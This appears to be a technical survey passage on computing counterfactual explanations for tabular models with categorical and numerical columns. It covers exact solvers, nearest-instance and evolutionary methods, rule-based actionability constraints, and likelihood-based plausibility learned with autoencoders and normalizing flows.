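| Model | Adult | Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.6 seconds | 11 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Decision tree | 9.6 seconds | 7.6 seconds | 5.7 seconds |
| Random forest | 56 seconds | 41 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Neural network | 9.5 hours | 55 minutes | 3 minutes |

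The network had only two hidden layers of ten units each. The paper's text gives an upper limit of three hours for networks, but its table shows much longer averages on Adult.

### Decision trees and forests

Decision trees suit exact search because gradients are no help with them. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is at least 54, and gives the same output to every row that ends at the same leaf. Raising an income from 40 to 41 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. At the threshold the output jumps, so the gradient is undefined.

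Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, find the point nearest to the person within each leaf that gives the desired decision, then keep the best of these points. When every question in the tree concerns a single column, each leaf is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each quantity, and the best value is the median of the person's value and the two limits. If a leaf covers incomes from 46 to 60, a person who earns 40 has to move to 46, one who earns 50 needs no change, and one who earns 70 has to drop to 60.

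Suppose a bank's tree approves anyone who earns at least 54 and any homeowner who earns between 34 and 54. The applicant's nearest point in the first leaf has an income of 54, and the nearest point in the second has home ownership, so the program only needs to compare the two distances. Oblique trees, which split on weighted sums of several columns, need a small integer program for each leaf. The method took less than a second per explanation on all six datasets.

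Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also tried relaxing the categories and rounding them at the end, but the results could be far from optimal or fail to get the desired decision. Feature Tweaking also often failed when they rounded its output. It succeeded for 28% of rows on Adult and 22% on Credit, compared with 100% on the other four datasets, which include handwritten digits and spam.

An optimal counterfactual can still be useless. For a 25-year-old man whose income the tree predicted to be below $50,000 a year, the nearest counterfactual changed his race, moved his native country from the United States to Peru and added 1 to his capital loss. After Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada held his race, native country and sex constant, the next counterfactual gave him a vocational degree, a spouse in the armed forces and one hour less work a week.

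A random forest combines the votes of many trees, and each row lands in one leaf of every tree. With 100 trees of 32 leaves each, there are up to 32¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, too many to check one by one. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) instead describes the whole forest in one integer program, called OCEAN, which has four parts.

1. For each level of each tree, a yes-or-no variable records whether the row goes left or right. A tree with five levels of questions needs five of these variables, even though it can contain 31 questions.
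2. For each categorical column, the indicators add up to 1. If the row takes the "owns" branch in one tree, the indicator for owning has to be 1, so no other tree can treat the same person as a renter.
3. The combined votes have to favour the desired decision.
4. Among all rows that meet these conditions, the solver minimises the distance.

Users can enter effort directly by giving each category its own penalty. For example, a bank could give moving in with family a lower penalty than buying a home.

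Parmentier and Vidal compared OCEAN with other methods on 20 refused rows from each of eight datasets, using forests of 100 trees. OCEAN took 0.5 to 3 seconds per explanation on average. MACE took 16 to 41 seconds on four of the datasets and exceeded the 900-second limit on the other four. Feature Tweaking found no counterfactuals on two datasets, and on the others its counterfactuals were 1.4 to 31.7 times as far from the original row as the optimal ones. Twenty rows per dataset is a small sample, but the differences are large.

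Other kinds of solver can also find counterfactuals. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) introduces a constraint programming formulation, in which the solver picks each variable's value from a finite list and rules out values that conflict with earlier choices. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes constraint programming as the most versatile option for forests. MaxSAT solvers, which work with yes-or-no clauses, do best when each tree casts a single vote instead of reporting probabilities.

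### Preparing the answers in advance

OCEAN solves a new problem for every applicant, even though the forest stays the same. *Counterfactual Maps*, a 2026 paper that Vidal co-wrote, does most of the computation once per forest. The program first converts the forest into a set of boxes that don't overlap, each with one decision, without changing the decision for any row. It then groups the boxes for each decision into a hierarchy of larger boxes. To answer a query, it finds the nearest box with the desired decision and moves the row to the closest point in it. The program can skip everything inside a larger box that is farther away than the best result so far, because nothing in it can be closer. The result is still exactly optimal, as it is with OCEAN.

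These are the times in seconds for forests of 100 trees with up to five levels of questions:

| Dataset | OCEAN, 1,000 explanations | Maps, preparation | Maps, 1,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 619 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| FICO | 1,273 | 0.9 | 17.6 |
| Breast cancer | 1,143 | 557 | 45.2 |
| Seeds | 5,069 | 120 | 8.5 |
| Diabetes | 42,983 | 467 | 32.1 |

The preparation saves more time than it takes from the first explanation on COMPAS and FICO, but only after about 500 explanations on the breast cancer data.

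Numerical columns are a bigger obstacle here than categorical ones. A forest can split a numerical column at dozens of thresholds, each of which can divide the space into more boxes, while it can split a column with two categories in only one way. The FICO data are quick to prepare partly because this version has no numerical columns.

Methods without a guarantee did worse on the same forests. Feature Tweaking found no valid row for 41% to 93% of queries. DiCE's random sampling failed for 1% to 17% of queries, and its valid rows were up to 4.8 times as far away as necessary. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) introduced LIRE, which searches only the boxes that contain training rows. LIRE always found a valid row and was faster than the maps on every dataset except FICO, but its rows were up to 3.4 times as far away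 as the optimum.

Preparation takes longer for larger forests. It took almost two hours for 1,000 trees with up to ten levels on the breast cancer data. A variant stops after a million boxes and keeps track of the regions it hasn't examined. If the nearest finished box is closer than the nearest unexamined region, the answer is certain to be optimal. This reduced the preparation to three minutes, and every answer in the tests was still provably optimal.

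### Copying values from a real row

A solver needs access to the model's internals, which a bank that buys its scores from another company may not have. Other methods need only the model's output for each row they submit. *NICE* (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations; Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) starts from a real person who got the desired decision and works in four steps.

1. Among the training rows that have the desired outcome and that the model classifies correctly, find the one nearest to the query row by Manhattan-overlap distance, which scales quantities by their range.
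2. List the columns in which the two rows differ.
3. Copy each of those values into the query row separately, score the results and keep the best one.
4. If the decision has changed, stop. Otherwise, repeat the third step with the remaining columns.

Suppose the nearest approved person to the loan applicant earns 52, lives with family and has a master's degree. Copying the income raises the applicant's score from −0.7 to −0.1. Copying the housing instead would give −0.3 and copying the degree would give −0.2, so NICE copies the income. The applicant now earns 52 and still rents. Copying the housing next would give 0.3 and copying the degree would give 0.4, so NICE copies the degree and stops.

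The result is coherent because every value comes from a real row. It is also valid, which NICE guarantees as long as a suitable neighbour exists, because in the worst case it copies all of the neighbour's values. But the result isn't optimal, because NICE can only use the neighbour's income of 52, when 44 would have been enough with a master's degree. It can't include buying a home either, because this neighbour doesn't own one. Mixing the values of two real people can also produce an implausible person.

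The version in this example picks the change that raises the score most, which keeps the number of changes low. Another version picks the change with the largest gain per unit of distance. With incomes that range over 100 thousand, any raise gains 5 points per unit of distance, while owning a home would gain only 1. This version therefore copies income before any category. A third version also favours rows that an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild the data, can reproduce accurately.

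Brughmans and colleagues ran four versions of NICE and six other methods on 40 datasets, with a neural network and a random forest for each dataset, and produced explanations for 200 rows per model. NICE always found a valid row, as did the What-If Tool, which returns the nearest real row with the other decision. The other five methods succeeded for 39% to 78% of rows. NICE took 4 to 81 milliseconds on average with the neural networks and up to 2.1 seconds with the forests. DiCE took about two minutes with the networks and 34 minutes with the forests, but in this comparison it estimated gradients from the model's outputs, which is much slower than getting them directly from a network.

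The version that aims for few changes ranked best on sparsity with both kinds of model. Unaltered real rows were more plausible and more likely to get the desired decision from a different model. Of the real rows that NICE chose for the neural networks, 94% also got the desired decision from the random forest, compared with 68% of the rows with few changes.

### Evolution within each column

Evolutionary search doesn't need a real row to start from. *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations* (Virgolin and Fracaros, 2023) describes CoGS, which starts with 1,000 candidate rows whose values are partly random and partly copied from the query row. In each of 100 rounds, it swaps column values between pairs of candidates, changes some values at random and favours the better rows when it picks the next set.

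How a value is altered depends on its column's type. A categorical value changes to another category at random, so renting becomes living with family or owning with equal probability. A numerical value moves up or down by a random amount, at most an eighth of its range. Candidates therefore never contain a blend of categories, and the method doesn't have to impose an order on unordered columns.

CoGS minimises

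½ × Gower distance + ½ × share of columns changed + (1 if the decision is wrong)

The first two terms add up to at most 1, so a valid row never ranks below an invalid one, however far away the valid row is. This makes validity almost a hard constraint, although the search can still end without finding a valid row.

Virgolin and Fracaros kept the best of five runs for each query. On five datasets with two kinds of model, CoGS and DiCE's evolutionary search both found valid rows every time. Growing Spheres, which samples points at increasing distances from the query, can handle only numbers, so they coded categories as integers and rounded the results. It succeeded for every row on the dataset with a single categorical column and for 25% to 89% of rows on the others, which is consistent with rounding causing the failures. Nelder-Mead, which also used rounded integers, did badly on every dataset,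 including the one with a single categorical column, so its failures must have another cause as well.

CoGS usually found closer rows than DiCE, but neither can show how far its answer is from the optimum.

### Guarantees, models and categories

All the methods in the table below return coherent rows. The exact methods also return a valid row if one exists and the solver has time to finish. NICE guarantees validity if the training data contain a suitable neighbour, but CoGS doesn't.

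| Method | Models it accepts | Finds the nearest row | Effect of one more category in a column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's program | linear | yes | one more yes-or-no variable |
| MACE | any that translate into formulas | within ε | a longer formula |
| Leaf by leaf | a single decision tree | yes | one more yes-or-no variable |
| OCEAN | forests and boosted trees | yes | one more variable, which comes out whole by itself |
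| Counterfactual Maps | forests and boosted trees | yes | more boxes, if the trees ask about it |
| NICE | any, from outputs alone | no | no extra steps |
| CoGS | any, from outputs alone | no | one more value to try |

In OCEAN, the path through the trees already determines the answers about each category, so the solver doesn't have to branch on the indicators. NICE scales well because it considers only the neighbour's category, however many the column has. A table with 200 occupations takes it no longer than a table with two, but it can suggest at most one of the other 199 to the applicant.

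### How hard the problem is

*Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* notes that finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-hard for forests. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) collects the known results and finds that the problem is hard for ensembles and most single models. The exceptions are decision trees, the closely related decision diagrams, and monotonic classifiers, whose output can only rise or only fall as an input increases. Almost all of these results assume two-valued columns, so they give little evidence of how mixing column types affects the difficulty.

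Finding the closest counterfactual can be difficult even for a linear model. Each column of the loan application can be changed in several ways, each with a distance and a gain in score, and the task is to gain 0.7 points with the smallest total distance. This is a form of the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem about choosing items under a limit. The problem is easy if the distance only counts changed columns, because the program can then take the largest gains first until it reaches the threshold.

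Hardness results describe how worst-case difficulty grows with problem size, but a particular table can be small enough to check every possible row. The COMPAS data have three columns with two values each, three age groups and a count of earlier offences. If the count runs from 0 to 40, there are 984 possible rows, and a program can score them all with any model. This would take far less than the three minutes MACE needed with a neural network.

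Checking every combination is infeasible for larger tables, but solvers can often discard most combinations without examining them. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada expect this to work in many practical cases because tables with categorical columns tend to have few columns and few categories. Solvers have also improved, and Parmentier and Vidal cite an estimate that the computation needed to solve the same integer programs has fallen by a factor of 10¹¹.

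Search time also depends on the model, so even a small table can take a long time. In MACE's tests on the 12-column Adult dataset, replacing logistic regression with a neural network of 20 hidden units increased the average time from under four seconds to more than nine hours.

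## Plausibility and actionability stated as rules

A search can return a legal value in every column and still describe someone who can't exist. In the Adult data, relationship can be "husband" and marital status can be "never married", but nobody can be both. A change can also be impossible even when the new row is ordinary. Plenty of 30-year-olds have a master's degree, but a 30-year-old with only a bachelor's can't earn one without getting older.

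A row can be possible, common or reachable for a given person, and these are separate properties. No one can be a husband who has never married, while a nineteen-year-old with a master's degree is possible but rare. Many people have never married, but a widow can't return to that status. Rules work well for checking whether a row is possible and reachable. Judging how common it is requires an estimate of likelihood, which other methods learn from data.

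The definition of a counterfactual in *GeCo* (Schleich and Zhang, 2021), an evolutionary search program, requires the row to belong to both a set of plausible rows, which is the same for everyone, and a set of feasible rows, which depends on the query row. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) makes the same distinction but calls the first set feasible and the second plausible.

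Searches without such rules often produce impossible changes. Nearly 80% of DiCE's counterfactuals on Adult changed the person's education, and Mothilal and colleagues found that over a third of those were infeasible. Most of the infeasible ones added a degree without increasing the person's age. For people who already had an advanced degree, up to half of the counterfactuals gave them a lower one. Mothilal and colleagues filtered out infeasible counterfactuals after the search, but they note that applying the rules during the search would be more efficient.

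### Five kinds of rule

Most of the examples below come from *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023). A prime marks the value in the changed row.

| Kind of rule | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed column | the number of dependants stays the same | dependants′ = dependants |
| Allowed range | a person has at most 10 accounts | accounts′ is a whole number from 0 to 10 |
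| One-way change | education can only rise | education′ ≥ education |
| Link between columns | a person without a job works no hours | hours′ ≤ 168 × employed′ |
| Causal rule | each extra year at an address adds a year of age | age′ − age = residence′ − residence |

In the fourth formula, "employed" is 0 or 1 and 168 is the number of hours in a week. The formula therefore limits an unemployed person to 0 hours of work and an employed person to at most 168.

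The person who receives the explanation can set the ranges. *Introducing User Feedback-Based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo, 2024) lets users choose which columns may change and by how much. In one example, a counterfactual row would be approved for the loan but exceeds the applicant's own limits on the mortgage, so it is valid but not actionable. The experiments simulated these choices instead of asking real applicants.

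A causal rule, unlike a link, has a direction. Retiring reduces a person's working days to zero, but a week without work doesn't make someone retired. A causal rule can also change a column that nobody can change directly. In Kothari and colleagues' method, a person can't choose a new age, but adding two years of account history also adds two years to their age.

Schleich and Zhang give a rule that anyone who gets a higher degree must become more than four years older, which means at least five in whole years. The added age can affect the decision. Suppose the bank also deducted 0.05 points for each added year. With a master's degree and a move to the family home, the loan applicant would score 0.2 if they didn't age, but five added years would reduce the score to −0.05, and the bank would refuse the loan.

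Some causal rules are more open to dispute. Duong and colleagues argue that education determines occupation, so changing occupation without changing education is infeasible, but many people change jobs without a new qualification. Their method treats the relationship as a preference rather than a strict rule. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that calculate each column from its causes, and penalises rows that differ from the calculated values. This allows exceptions, but it can't guarantee that a row obeys the rule.

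Reaching a counterfactual row can also take several steps in a particular order. *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP* (2025) treats this as a planning problem, with the query row as the start and the counterfactual as the goal. ASP stands for answer set programming, in which a programmer states logical rules and a solver finds every solution that satisfies them.

### Denial constraints

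A denial constraint is a statement that certain values may not occur together. Database researchers developed these constraints to catch errors in stored data. The one for the impossible husband is

for every row t: not (t.relationship = husband and t.marital status = never married)

A denial constraint can also compare two rows. Under one such constraint on New York property data, no property can have more bedrooms and more bathrooms but less floor area than another of the same type. Each property in the data therefore rules out some combinations of values for a counterfactual.

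Asael and colleagues built denial constraints into a counterfactual search in August 2026. They found the two-row constraints with FastADC, a program that mines them from a table. For Adult and the property data, they selected the meaningful ones and added one-row constraints by hand. FastADC found 2,566 constraints in a census table, and they used a random sample of 200 to keep the search manageable.

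The search repairs DiCE's suggestions:

1. DiCE proposes several counterfactuals. It respects the fixed columns but ignores the denial constraints.
2. A solver replaces each proposal with the nearest row that satisfies every constraint.
3. The classifier scores the repaired row. If the row gets the desired decision, the program keeps it.
4. If not, the program runs DiCE again, starting from the repaired row. Once it has enough valid rows, it picks a set that is both close and varied.

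In the main example, the model values a Manhattan condo with one bedroom, one bathroom and 679 square feet at less than $1 million. DiCE proposes enlarging it to 1,750 square feet. But the data contain a condo with three bedrooms and two bathrooms in 704 square feet, so the constraint limits a condo with one bedroom and one bathroom to that size. The solver shrinks the proposal to 704 square feet, and the model again values it below $1 million. After another round, the program returns a condo with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 1,568 square feet.

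This example shows two weaknesses of the rules. One unusually small condo prevents the search from suggesting a one-bedroom, one-bathroom condo of 800 square feet, even though such a condo is realistic. The final suggestion follows all the rules, but few one-bedroom condos have three bathrooms.

In the experiments, every DiCE counterfactual on Adult and on a synthetic tax table broke at least one constraint, as did 97.1% on the property data and 55.9% on the census data. The repaired rows broke none. Compared with DiCE's counterfactuals, they were less than 10% farther from the query row on Adult and the tax table, about 31% farther on the census data, and 36–45% closer on the property data. The search took up to 10.5 times as long as DiCE alone. Even deciding whether any row satisfies a set of one-row constraints is NP-hard. On the census data, a plain solver took over five hours, and the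 optimised version took about five minutes.

The zero follows from the design, because the program only returns rows that satisfy the constraints used to score it. On the census data, that guarantee covers only the 200 sampled constraints, not the other 2,366. The tests also used only ten query rows per dataset.

Denial constraints restrict which rows can exist, but they don't address whether a particular person could get from one row to another. A constraint against doctorates for people under 17 allows a 40-year-old to gain a doctorate and still be 40. Asael and colleagues keep age fixed on the Adult dataset, so every counterfactual that adds a degree leaves the person's age unchanged. Their method can discourage impossible changes by assigning them larger distances. In one test, they set the distance from widowed to never married to infinity and the distance from farming to a professional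 job to 4. Measured by the ordinary distance, the repaired rows were no farther away on average than before.

Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, apply rules from the start instead of repairing rows later. They use five columns of the Adult dataset, with age and sex fixed. Education can move only to a neighbouring level, occupation only along a list of plausible career moves, and working hours only by a limited amount. The program tries every allowed single change first, then combinations of two, and so on.

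On 1,000 test rows, DiCE found a valid row for 74.2% of people, but only 4.2% of its explanations obeyed these rules. All of PACE's explanations obeyed them, and they changed an average of 1.24 columns. PACE found valid rows for fewer people than DiCE, but a lower success rate isn't necessarily a defect, because some people may have no allowed changes that would lead to the desired decision. In this comparison, every method is again scored on rules that only one of them was built to follow.

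### How the encoding affects the rules

With an ordinal code for education, "education may only rise" takes one inequality, education′ ≥ education. With one-hot entries s, b and m for school, bachelor's and master's, the same rule takes several conditions:

m′ ≥ m

b′ + m′ ≥ b + m

s′ + b′ + m′ = 1, and each entry is 0 or 1

The loan applicant starts at (0, 1, 0), so the second line requires b′ + m′ to be at least 1. This rules out going back to a school certificate but allows a master's degree. A column with k levels needs k − 1 such inequalities. The sums are the bits of a thermometer code, so with that encoding the rule is that no bit may turn off, and the usual condition that the code is legal still applies.

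These encodings are easy to confuse. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example rule for one-hot entries that requires the bachelor's entry to be at least as large as the master's and the two to add up to 1. Together, these conditions rule out a master's degree. The inequality is correct for a thermometer code, where someone with a master's has both bits set to 1.

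Kothari and colleagues use a table of zeros and ones to record which changes from one category to another are possible in a nominal column, because an inequality can't express this. For marital status, such a table would allow a change from married to widowed but not from widowed to never married.

Some rules cannot be stated exactly once quantities are divided into bins. In Kothari and colleagues' version of Give Me Some Credit, three yes-or-no entries record whether monthly income is at least 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000, and age falls into four bands. These codes cannot exactly express a rule that limits a raise to 20%, or one that adds four years to someone's age.

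Schleich and Zhang avoid some of this work with a command that groups columns and allows only combinations that occur in the data. Grouping the one-hot entries for housing excludes every illegal list, and grouping education with income excludes pairs that no past applicant had. But a possible pair can be missing from the data by chance. If no past applicant with a bachelor's degree earned exactly 54 thousand, the program can't suggest that pair.

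In *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (September 2026), Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues let the recipient of an explanation describe each numerical column in words. Suppose someone calls an income up to 30 thousand low, 40 to 60 thousand medium, and 70 thousand or more high, with gradual transitions between them. An income of 35 thousand is then half low and half medium, or (0.5, 0.5, 0). As with one-hot codes, these entries must add up to 1, which DiCE's gradient search can't guarantee.

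They solve this by replacing the list with one position on a scale, where low is 0, medium is 0.5 and high is 1, so 35 thousand becomes 0.25. Any position on the scale converts back to a legal list. This works because the words have an order, so it could suit education but not housing. The method covers only numerical columns and is meant to find changes that people will notice, not plausible rows. With these words, the loan applicant's raise from 40 to 54 would go unnoticed, because both incomes are medium.

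### When no reachable row gets approval

Suppose the loan applicant has a fixed salary, can't afford to buy a home and has parents who live abroad. The only change they can make is to get a master's degree, which would raise their score from −0.7 to −0.2. The bank refuses them at either score, so they have no actionable counterfactual, even though the model approves many rows they can't reach.

Kothari and colleagues define the reachable set R(x) as every row that a person at x can reach under the rules. A person has no route to approval if the model rejects every row in R(x). In their smallest example, a lender uses only two yes-or-no columns, whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can change from no to yes but not back. The most accurate model rejects people with two yeses, and they can't move to any other row. The example has 42 such people, including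 15 who would have repaid.

Whether a person can reach the desired decision can depend on the limits placed on each column's values. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026), which studies models that make predictions from labelled examples supplied with the input, proves that if no column has limits, one changeable column is enough to give everyone a route to that decision. If all columns have limits and at least one is fixed, some people may have no route. A categorical column always has limits because its list of values is finite, but someone has to choose the limits for a numerical column. Loose limits allow unrealistic increases, while tight ones can make approval look impossible when it isn't.

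Kothari and colleagues check for such cases by dividing quantities into bins and using a solver to list every reachable row. Columns that no rule connects can be listed separately, which keeps the work manageable. The method then needs only the model's decision on each row, so it works with any model. The next table shows the share of refused people with no route to approval. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

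| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German Credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The choice of model can therefore affect what share of refused borrowers have no way to get approved. On the FICO data, XGBoost and the random forest are almost equally accurate, but this share is 9 percentage points higher with the random forest.

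Ordinary counterfactual methods can hide this problem. On the FICO data, DiCE returned changes that broke the rules for 42.1% of the borrowers XGBoost refused, and it returned nothing for another 21.1% who did have a route to approval. With only simple rules, such as fixed columns and whole numbers, Actionable Recourse returned a change for 99.9% of the borrowers logistic regression refused, but only 77.8% had any route under the full rules.

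These percentages depend on which changes the researchers allow. Kothari and colleagues call their rules indisputable, but for German Credit they don't allow the size or length of the loan to change. An applicant could ask to borrow less, so some people whom the method classifies as unable to change their outcome might be able to do so.

Lawless and colleagues check whole groups of possible people instead of the people in a dataset. Their program, ReVer, looks for ranges of values within which nobody can get the desired decision from a linear model. On the FICO data, checking only the known borrowers suggested that everyone could get the desired decision in 91.6% of 155 groups. ReVer proved this for only 54.2% of the groups, because the others included possible borrowers who could not get it but did not appear in the data.

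They also examined a points system that Pennsylvania developed to predict reoffending for use in sentencing. They held age and gender fixed but allowed every part of a person's criminal history to change. ReVer still found two groups, defined by age and gender, that could never count as low risk. ReVer needed only the published points, not data about defendants.

ReVer can often treat categories as continuous without the errors that affect gradient search. With a linear score, a blend of renting and owning gets a score between theirs, so if the blend passes, at least one of the real categories passes too. This proves that a route exists but doesn't identify the nearest one. The shortcut can fail when a rule links categories in different columns, such as the ban on husbands who have never married. ReVer then has to check some combinations separately.

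### Incomplete rules or no guarantee

The main objection to rules is that they take a lot of work and never cover everything. For the FICO data, Kothari and colleagues specified limits for 43 encoded columns and then added 20 rules connecting them. Rules can also contain mistakes. In their example for employment and hours, the printed inequality is reversed, which would allow an unemployed person to work 40 hours. In their published rules for Give Me Some Credit, the entries for real estate loans can only increase according to a table, but can only decrease according to a separate list. Enforcing both would freeze these entries and could make people appear to have no recourse when they do.

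Asael and colleagues reply that learned models offer no guarantee. They tested four methods from the CARLA library on Adult, including C-CHVAE, which learns what typical rows look like. Every legal row the methods returned broke at least one constraint. They add that mining reduces the work, and that overly specific constraints narrow the choice but don't let invalid rows through.

The test shows that a row can resemble the data and still break exact rules, but it exaggerates how many of the rows were impossible. DiCE's rows on Adult broke an average of 4.16 constraints each, of which only 0.82 were one-row constraints, the kind that Asael and colleagues wrote by hand. A mined constraint can hold in 30,000 rows because nobody in the sample was an exception, so a row that breaks it may still be possible. Narrowing the choice of counterfactuals can also remove the only change that a person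 could make.

An incomplete set of rules can still prove that a person has no route to the desired prediction. Adding a rule never enlarges the set of rows a person can reach, so anyone without a route under a few correct rules has none under the full set. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using such checks to show that a model leaves some people without a route, but not to certify that the model is safe. If a rule is disputed, they suggest repeating the check with only the rules that everyone accepts.

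I think there is a strong case for using rules to exclude impossible combinations and irreversible changes. A one-line rule can forbid never-married husbands, which a learned model isn't guaranteed to avoid. The case is weaker for combinations that are merely unusual, such as a one-bedroom condo with three bathrooms, because a strict ban would also exclude the few that exist.

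## Plausibility learned from data

Rules can exclude a husband who has never married, but they don't show which of the remaining combinations are common. A program can estimate this by fitting a statistical model to the table and computing each row's likelihood, which is high for rows that resemble many others in the data and low for rows that resemble few. This method doesn't require handwritten rules, and it measures plausibility by degree.

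### Likelihood in a mixed table

For a category, the likelihood is a probability. If half of the bank's past applicants rent, renting has a probability of 0.5. A quantity that can take any value needs a density instead, because hardly anyone earns exactly 40,000.00. A density is a probability per unit, such as 0.025 per thousand of income, and it can be greater than 1. The likelihood of a complete row multiplies the two:

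likelihood = P(housing, education) × p(income | housing, education)

The second factor is the density of income among people with that housing and education.

Suppose 30% of past applicants rent and have a bachelor's degree, and their incomes are spread evenly from 30 to 70 thousand. The income density in this group is 1/40, or 0.025, so a row with an income of 40 has a likelihood of 0.3 × 0.025 = 0.0075. Another 5% own a home and have only a school certificate, and their incomes are spread evenly from 38 to 42. The density in this group is 1/4, so a row with the same income has a likelihood of 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The second row has the higher likelihood, although its group is one sixth the size, because the incomes in that group are closer together.

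Recording income in single units instead of thousands divides both densities by 1,000 and leaves their order unchanged. Replacing income with its logarithm, a common step in data preparation, multiplies each row's density by its income, which can change the order of rows with different incomes.

Units affect which values look more likely when one column holds both a category and a quantity. Suppose 10% of patients receive no drug, and the rest receive doses spread evenly up to 450 milligrams. A dose of zero has a probability of 0.1, while a dose of 50 milligrams has a density of 0.002 per milligram, or 2 per gram. Zero therefore looks more likely than 50 milligrams if the table uses milligrams, but less likely if it uses grams.

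### Searching in latent space

The first methods to learn plausibility searched the latent space of a variational autoencoder, as TABCF does, rather than computing a likelihood for each candidate. The encoder turns each row into a small cloud of points. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the clouds near the origin, so most points there decode to something resembling the data.

The decoder needs a different kind of output for each kind of column. For income it can return a single number. For housing it returns three scores, a₁ to a₃, and converts them to probabilities:

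pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

Scores of 1.2, 0.1 and 1.5 give probabilities of 0.37 for renting, 0.12 for living with family and 0.50 for owning. The decoded row takes the most probable category, here owning, so it always has one legal category.

Choosing each column's category separately can still produce an impossible combination. For a point halfway between a group of husbands and a group of people who have never married, the decoder might give "husband" a probability of 0.51 and "never married" a probability of 0.52. Each is the most likely value in its column, so the decoder returns both. This may be one reason every legal row from C-CHVAE and three other methods broke a constraint in Asael and colleagues' test.

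REVISE, from 2019, follows the classifier's gradient through the decoder. If G(z) is the row decoded from the point z, the search minimises

decision loss for G(z) + λ × d(x, G(z))

The distance is measured between rows, not latent points. C-CHVAE, from 2020, samples latent points at random instead of following a gradient. It builds on Nazabal and colleagues' autoencoder for mixed data and takes the fixed columns as an extra input, so that the decoder can adapt the other columns to them.

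A decoder trained on real rows can also return impossible quantities. *MCCE* (Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues, 2021) lists the counterfactuals that several methods gave for the first person in its Adult test. CLUE, which also searches an autoencoder's latent space, returned a negative capital loss. CRUDS, another method that models how the columns depend on each other, nearly doubled the person's age and years of education.

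### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is a neural network that maps rows to latent points and can be run exactly in reverse. Each row has one latent point and each point has one row, so nothing is lost in reconstruction. Training shapes the map g so that the latent points follow a simple distribution, usually a normal one. The likelihood of a row x is then

log p(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|

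The first term is the log-density at the latent point. The second corrects for how much the map stretches or squeezes the space around x.

Suppose a table has one column, income in thousands, which is normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. The map g(x) = (x − 40)/10 turns this into a standard normal distribution. An income of 54 maps to 1.4, where the standard normal density is 0.150. The map shrinks distances by a factor of 10, so the density of income at 54 is 0.150/10 = 0.015 per thousand.

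Flows need continuous columns. If the housing column contains only the codes 0, 1 and 2, a flow can place a narrow spike of density on each code. Halving the width of the spikes doubles their height, so the likelihood can grow without limit while the model learns nothing more about housing.

One remedy, called dequantization, adds a random amount u between 0 and 1 to each code. Renting, coded 2, becomes a number between 2 and 3, and dropping the decimals recovers the category. The probability of renting is now the total density between 2 and 3. In the variational form of the technique, a second model q learns which noise to add, and training uses the inequality

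log P(x) ≥ average over u of [log p(x + u) − log q(u | x)]

The right-hand side can't exceed the log-probability of a real category, so narrower spikes no longer raise it indefinitely.

The noise fills the gaps between codes but keeps their order. With alphabetical codes, owning occupies the interval from 1 to 2, between living with family and renting. A flow with several columns can learn to work around this order, but the likelihood doesn't specifically reward doing so. Sumiya and Shouno similarly criticise dequantization because the resulting numbers don't reflect any real closeness between categories. Furman and colleagues evaluate plausibility using the log-likelihood of a flow fitted after adding such noise to the categorical columns, so their score can depend partly on how the categories were numbered.

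### CeFlow and FastDCFlow

Duong, Li and Xu (2023), in *CeFlow*, used a dequantized flow to replace the search with a single shift:

1. Train the flow, and map all the rows into latent space.
2. Average the latent points of the rows that the classifier refuses, and separately those that it approves.
3. Add a fraction α of the difference between the two averages to the query row's point.
4. Run the flow in reverse to get the counterfactual.

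If the refused rows average (1, 2) and the approved rows average (3, −1), the difference between the averages is (2, −3). With α = 0.8, adding α times this difference moves a person at (0.5, 2.5) to (2.1, 0.1). The paper gives the difference as an absolute value, which would turn (2, −3) into (2, 3) and raise the second coordinate instead of lowering it.

On Adult, COMPAS and a law school dataset, every CeFlow counterfactual got the desired decision, and CeFlow took 72% to 94% less time than the six competing methods. Its other advantages were small. On Adult, its average L1 distance was 2.964, compared with 2.991 for the next best method, and its log-density was −23.46, compared with −23.57. The law school data had no categorical columns, so only Adult and COMPAS test how CeFlow handles categories. The significance tests are also hard to accept, because Duong and colleagues report p-values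 below 0.05 for every comparison, including comparisons of success rates in which both methods scored 100%.

The shift also has the same direction for everyone with the same decision. The method can therefore suggest a change of housing to one refused applicant and a raise to another only because of how the flow maps the shifted points back to rows.

FastDCFlow, the generator that Sumiya and Shouno used in their comparison of encodings, replaces each category with its mean outcome instead of adding noise. These codes have a meaningful order but are still discrete. The housing column, for example, has three codes, or up to 30 when each training row gets its code from one of ten splits of the data, so the flow can still form spikes.

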